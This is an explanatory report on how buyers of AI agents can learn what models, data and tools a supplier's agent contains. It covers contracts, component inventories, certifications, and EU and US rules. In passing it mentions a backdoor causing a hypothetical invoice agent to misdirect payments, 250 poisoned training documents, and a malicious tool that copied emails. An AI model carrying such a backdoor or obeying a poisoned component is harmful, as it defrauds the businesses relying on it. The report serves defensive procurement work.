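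Loeb & Loeb also advise buyers to map which firms process their data, where they do so and what data each one gets. In the EU, data protection law already requires part of this. Invoices usually contain personal data, such as the names of contacts, so the supplier needs the wholesaler's authorisation for any subcontractor that handles the invoices. If the authorisation is general, the supplier must announce changes and let the wholesaler object. The supplier must also allow audits of how it handles the data.

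But a list of subcontractors may not cover every component. It would name a laboratory that the supplier pays to run the model, but not one whose open-weight model the supplier downloaded and runs itself. Similarly, a list from Cursor could have included the hosting firm Fireworks AI and left out Moonshot.

A supplier also can't grant audit rights that it doesn't have. If it built its agent on GPT or Claude, it has no weights to show an auditor. The invoice agent's supplier has the model's weights, but an audit might cost the wholesaler more than a year's use of the agent, so an audit clause would mostly serve as a deterrent.

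The liability clause can limit how much the wholesaler recovers if the supplier breaks the contract. Suppose the agent costs $9,000 a year and the contract limits liability to one year's fees. If a backdoor misdirected $15,000 and the wholesaler couldn't get the money back, the supplier would owe it at most $9,000. The wholesaler would also have to show that the supplier broke the contract, which is much easier if the contract names a base model and an auditor finds a different one.

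### Requiring suppliers to know their components

A buyer could demand an AIBOM, but no minimum content has been agreed for one. Friedman and Leiserson therefore suggest starting with a more basic requirement that the supplier know what is in its product, be able to answer questions about it, and know what information it lacks.

Friedman and Leiserson would extend a precedent from the payment card industry to models and datasets. Version 4.0 of the industry's security standard requires companies that handle card data to keep an inventory of their custom software and the third-party components in it, but doesn't prescribe a format or require companies to share the inventory. Friedman and Leiserson's sample clause also covers tools and services, and requires records that let the supplier quickly assess whether a newly discovered problem affects the product.

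With such an inventory, the supplier could respond to a customer's warning about a library by saying whether the agent contains that library. It could also answer questions about a whole category, such as whether any training data came from outside a data protection regime, without revealing its full list of datasets.

The weakness is that the customer never sees the inventory and has to rely on self-attestation, the supplier's own statement that adequate records exist. Friedman and Leiserson think contract law and laws against false claims would help if the requirement were clear enough, and that outside certification could also help.

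A deployer can also test the statement with one question before signing. The wholesaler could ask whether the agent has ever contained version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM and give the supplier two days to reply. A supplier with a proper inventory could look this up in minutes. The wholesaler still couldn't verify the answer, but a supplier that needed three weeks would show that its records were poor.

Friedman and Leiserson point out that if the contract requires a full AIBOM instead, omitting a component from the list can itself be a breach, so the customer needn't argue about whether the supplier was careful enough. For riskier uses, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that buyers consider requiring suppliers to update the list promptly whenever a model, dataset or component changes.

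### What certificates cover

A small buyer that can't audit a supplier can ask whether somebody else has. Suppliers of agents mainly offer three kinds of evidence:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How a company manages its AI work | A service's security controls, and sometimes its privacy or confidentiality controls | A particular agent as deployed |
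| What a customer can get | A certificate that states its scope | A detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | A certificate for that agent |
| Who checks | A certification body | An accounting firm | An accredited assessor |

**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for managing AI. A certified company has to assess its AI risks, assign responsibilities and keep records, but it doesn't have to tell customers which base model it uses. According to Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Vendor Governance*, a company's place in the supply chain determines which controls it manages itself and which it only oversees at its vendors. The invoice agent's supplier would manage its own fine-tuning but only oversee the laboratory. The wholesaler should ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company uses and explains why it left out the others.

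**SOC 2** comes from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. The report is more informative than an ISO certificate because it describes the controls, the auditor's tests and any failures. It can also leave out the firms the supplier depends on. Under what auditors call the carve-out method, the report names a hosting firm or model provider but doesn't test its controls. Whitenack, in *Third-party AI vendor risk assessment*, adds that ordinary checks on hosted software often miss the origin of training data, chains of subcontractors and changes in a model's behaviour. (His company sells AI software.)

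**AIUC-1** is the closest match to the wholesaler's problem. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it for agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says it includes adversarial testing and tests for unauthorised tool calls. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs it with SOC 2. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that this includes retesting every quarter, which suits a product that can change at any time.

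Suppliers of finance software have started to use AIUC-1. In November, BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The wholesaler could reasonably ask a supplier of invoice agents for the same certificate.

The certificate's coverage of the agent's components is less clear. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan of ReversingLabs, a security firm that sells software for scanning model files, writes that AIUC-1 treats scanning those files for malware as a supplemental control, not a required one, and that its checks on suppliers stop at the model provider.

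His second claim fits the summary in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, which describes a requirement for due diligence on "foundation and upstream model providers". That wording covers the laboratory that built the invoice agent's base model, and probably anyone who republished the model before it reached the supplier. It doesn't mention the independent developer of the mail server. A certified supplier could apparently have met this requirement and still installed postmark-mcp without investigating its publisher, although other parts of the certification might have revealed the copied emails.

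The claim about scanning is based on Vuksan's own reading of the standard. Even if he is right, optional scanning matters little for a supplier that loads only safetensors files. The gap around tools seems more serious, because real attackers have used tools.

HITRUST, which runs another certification scheme, has drafted a requirement for assessors to confirm that an organisation reviewed all model cards before deployment. This would make someone read the laboratory's documentation, but it wouldn't supply facts that the laboratory left out.

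With all these schemes, the supplier usually chooses and pays the assessor and negotiates what the assessment covers. The certificate may also cover only one of the supplier's products. The wholesaler should check the product name, dates and exclusions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* recommend that customers not rely solely on a provider's audits, and that they also assess their own settings and use of the AI at least once a year. For the wholesaler, that could mean reviewing the OAuth grant, the bank limits and the approval rules every year.

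### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document each model's abilities and limits, and the type and origin of its training data, for companies that build it into a product. They must also publish a summary of the training content. These duties began in August 2025, but makers have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties and can demand a more detailed technical file and fine companies that don't comply.

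The wholesaler has no right to the documentation, which goes to the supplier. Even the supplier might not get it for the invoice agent, because the Act exempts open-source models from the duty to provide it unless they are powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". Makers of exempt models still have to publish the summary.

The summary follows a template from the Commission. It names large public datasets and the web domains that contributed the most scraped text, and indicates whether the developer used artificial data. A deployer could learn from it that a model had trained on a certain public archive, but not whether 250 poisoned documents were among the billions of pages, because the summary doesn't list individual documents.

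These rules mostly don't cover fine-tuning data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a model maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor's reported figures for Composer 2 would put it well above that threshold. Fine-tuning on 10,000 invoices uses far less, so the invoice agent's supplier wouldn't have to publish anything about those invoices.

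The Act's stricter rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include agents that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not agents that book invoices. The supplier of a high-risk system must write technical documentation for the authorities, covering the system's components, training methods and datasets. The deployer gets instructions for use, which must explain the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, describe the training data. These instructions don't have to list the system's components, so Morgan Lewis is generous in calling them an "SBOM-type" disclosure.

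The rule on component suppliers may help more. A company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each firm that supplies a model, tool or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the seller needs to comply with the Act. The supplier of an AI recruitment agent could use this rule to press an AI lab for answers it would otherwise refuse to give. Free, open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if their weights are public.

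High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For most of the listed uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance, and an authority may ask for the documents later. Until the duties start, a deployer that wants the information in those documents has to require it in the contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM from 11 December 2027. The SBOM must be machine-readable and list at least the top-level dependencies, the components a product uses directly. An SBOM that meets this minimum could therefore omit a malicious library inside another library. Manufacturers must give the SBOM to the authorities on request but don't have to show it to customers.

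Since 11 September 2026, the Act has also required manufacturers to tell the authorities about severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must inform affected users too. Deployers may find these warnings more useful than the SBOM, because they arrive without anyone having to search a list.

Hosted agents mostly fall outside this Act because it covers products, and a purely hosted service isn't one. The Act does cover a server if the manufacturer built it for a product that can't work without it. A coding agent that runs on the customer's computer and depends on its maker's servers would therefore be covered, along with those servers. The invoice agent works through a mailbox and a website, with nothing to install, so this law probably doesn't require its supplier to give anyone an SBOM.

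### US federal rules

For a few years, US federal agencies had to obtain a signed form from the producer attesting to its secure development practices before using certain third-party software. In January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) ended that requirement. OMB, the White House budget office, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of genuine security. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs. It may still use the form, and it may write contracts that require the supplier to provide a current software bill of materials (SBOM) on request.

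A footnote in the memo tells agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud platform to ask for one of the "runtime production environment", meaning the software running on the supplier's servers. An SBOM made from the source code might show only what the supplier meant to install and miss a malicious library that the build system fetched. The wholesaler, or any other buyer of a hosted agent, could copy the footnote's wording into its contract.

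Other US rules do require component records, but not for customers. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to include an SBOM when they apply for approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient. The Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for connected vehicles, in a rule that restricts Chinese and Russian technology. Companies objected that the lists were sensitive. Morgan Lewis reports that the final rule requires companies only to certify that they have investigated their supply chains and to keep records that the department can request. This is close to the first step that Friedman and Leiserson propose for AI.

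In an April 2025 memo, OMB told federal agencies to favour American AI and to forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In a December 2025 memo, it told agencies that buy large language models to obtain basic documentation, such as a model card or data card. Agencies can start from these terms, while the wholesaler has no equivalent, but a model card can contain very little information.

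Some rules exclude suppliers by country. One US law requires government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directed the Pentagon to remove AI models by DeepSeek and its parent company from its systems. Several US states had already banned DeepSeek's app from government devices.

Country-of-origin restrictions are harder to apply to models than to chips. A company can find the DeepSeek app on a phone by its name, but an American supplier could fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model and sell the agent under its own brand. The buyer would need the supplier to disclose which models the agent was built on, and the rule would have to specify whether a fine-tuned version of a Chinese model still counts as Chinese. These restrictions are even harder to apply to training data collected from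 the web. A buyer with such a restriction should ask for a written statement identifying the base model and every earlier model it came from, as well as where the supplier is registered.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

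- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the commitment by hiring either a demanding auditor or a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai is right about these omissions, although she runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them.

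A deployer probably won't see any of these audits. The companies have agreed to announce only one item on the list, the timetable for safety controls, and no item requires them to publish an audit report or show it to customers. The reports are mainly for the board committee. A company might choose to release a summary, and a large customer might obtain more under a confidentiality agreement.

The audits also wouldn't answer most of the wholesaler's questions, even if the companies published them in full. They concern the laboratories' safety controls, so they wouldn't cover a supplier's fine-tuning data, its mail server or its OAuth tokens. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but no Chinese laboratory signed the accord, so it wouldn't help the wholesaler assess an agent built on Kimi or Qwen.

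### What a small buyer can get

A customer's size matters most in contract negotiations. A large bank can refuse to sign until the supplier accepts its terms, and EU law strengthens its position. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to include certain terms in their technology contracts. If a service supports a critical function, the contract must give the bank and its regulator rights to inspect and audit the supplier, so the bank can't lawfully buy that service from a supplier that refuses.

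The table shows what each buyer could plausibly get from a supplier like the invoice agent's. It is an estimate, because suppliers rarely publish their negotiated contracts.

| Evidence | Wholesaler | Large bank | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the base model | Probably, if it asks before signing | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of model changes | Perhaps, if other customers already get it | Yes, possibly with a right to object | Yes, if the contract requires it |
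| SOC 2 report or AIUC-1 certificate | Yes, if one exists | Yes, and it can ask for wider scope | Yes, plus the government's own security review for cloud services |
| Current SBOM | Perhaps, if the supplier already makes one | Yes | On request, if the agency adopts that term |
| Inspection of the weights and fine-tuning data | No | Perhaps, through an auditor | Perhaps, for sensitive uses |
| Liability above a year's fees | Unlikely | Often | Depends on the contract |

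None of these buyers can easily get the training data of a closed base model, because the supplier doesn't have it. Even a large bank would have to negotiate directly with the laboratory that trained the model, and would probably get a description rather than the data.

The wholesaler's best approach is to ask for documents that the supplier has already produced for somebody else. The supplier has little reason to write a new SBOM for a customer that pays $9,000 a year, but it can easily send a copy of one that a bank demanded. Small buyers could also share an auditor, as banks sometimes do when they audit their cloud providers. If 50 customers of the same supplier split a $100,000 audit, each would pay $2,000, although somebody would have to organise it and the supplier would have to agree.

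The wholesaler can also ask for terms that are easy for the supplier to accept: a written answer about the base model, a promise not to train on the wholesaler's invoices, prompt notice of any security incident, and the right to cancel without a penalty if the base model changes. A monthly contract makes that cancellation right mostly unnecessary. The wholesaler should ask while it is still comparing suppliers, because once it has connected its mailbox and retrained its clerks, leaving is harder and the supplier has less reason to answer.
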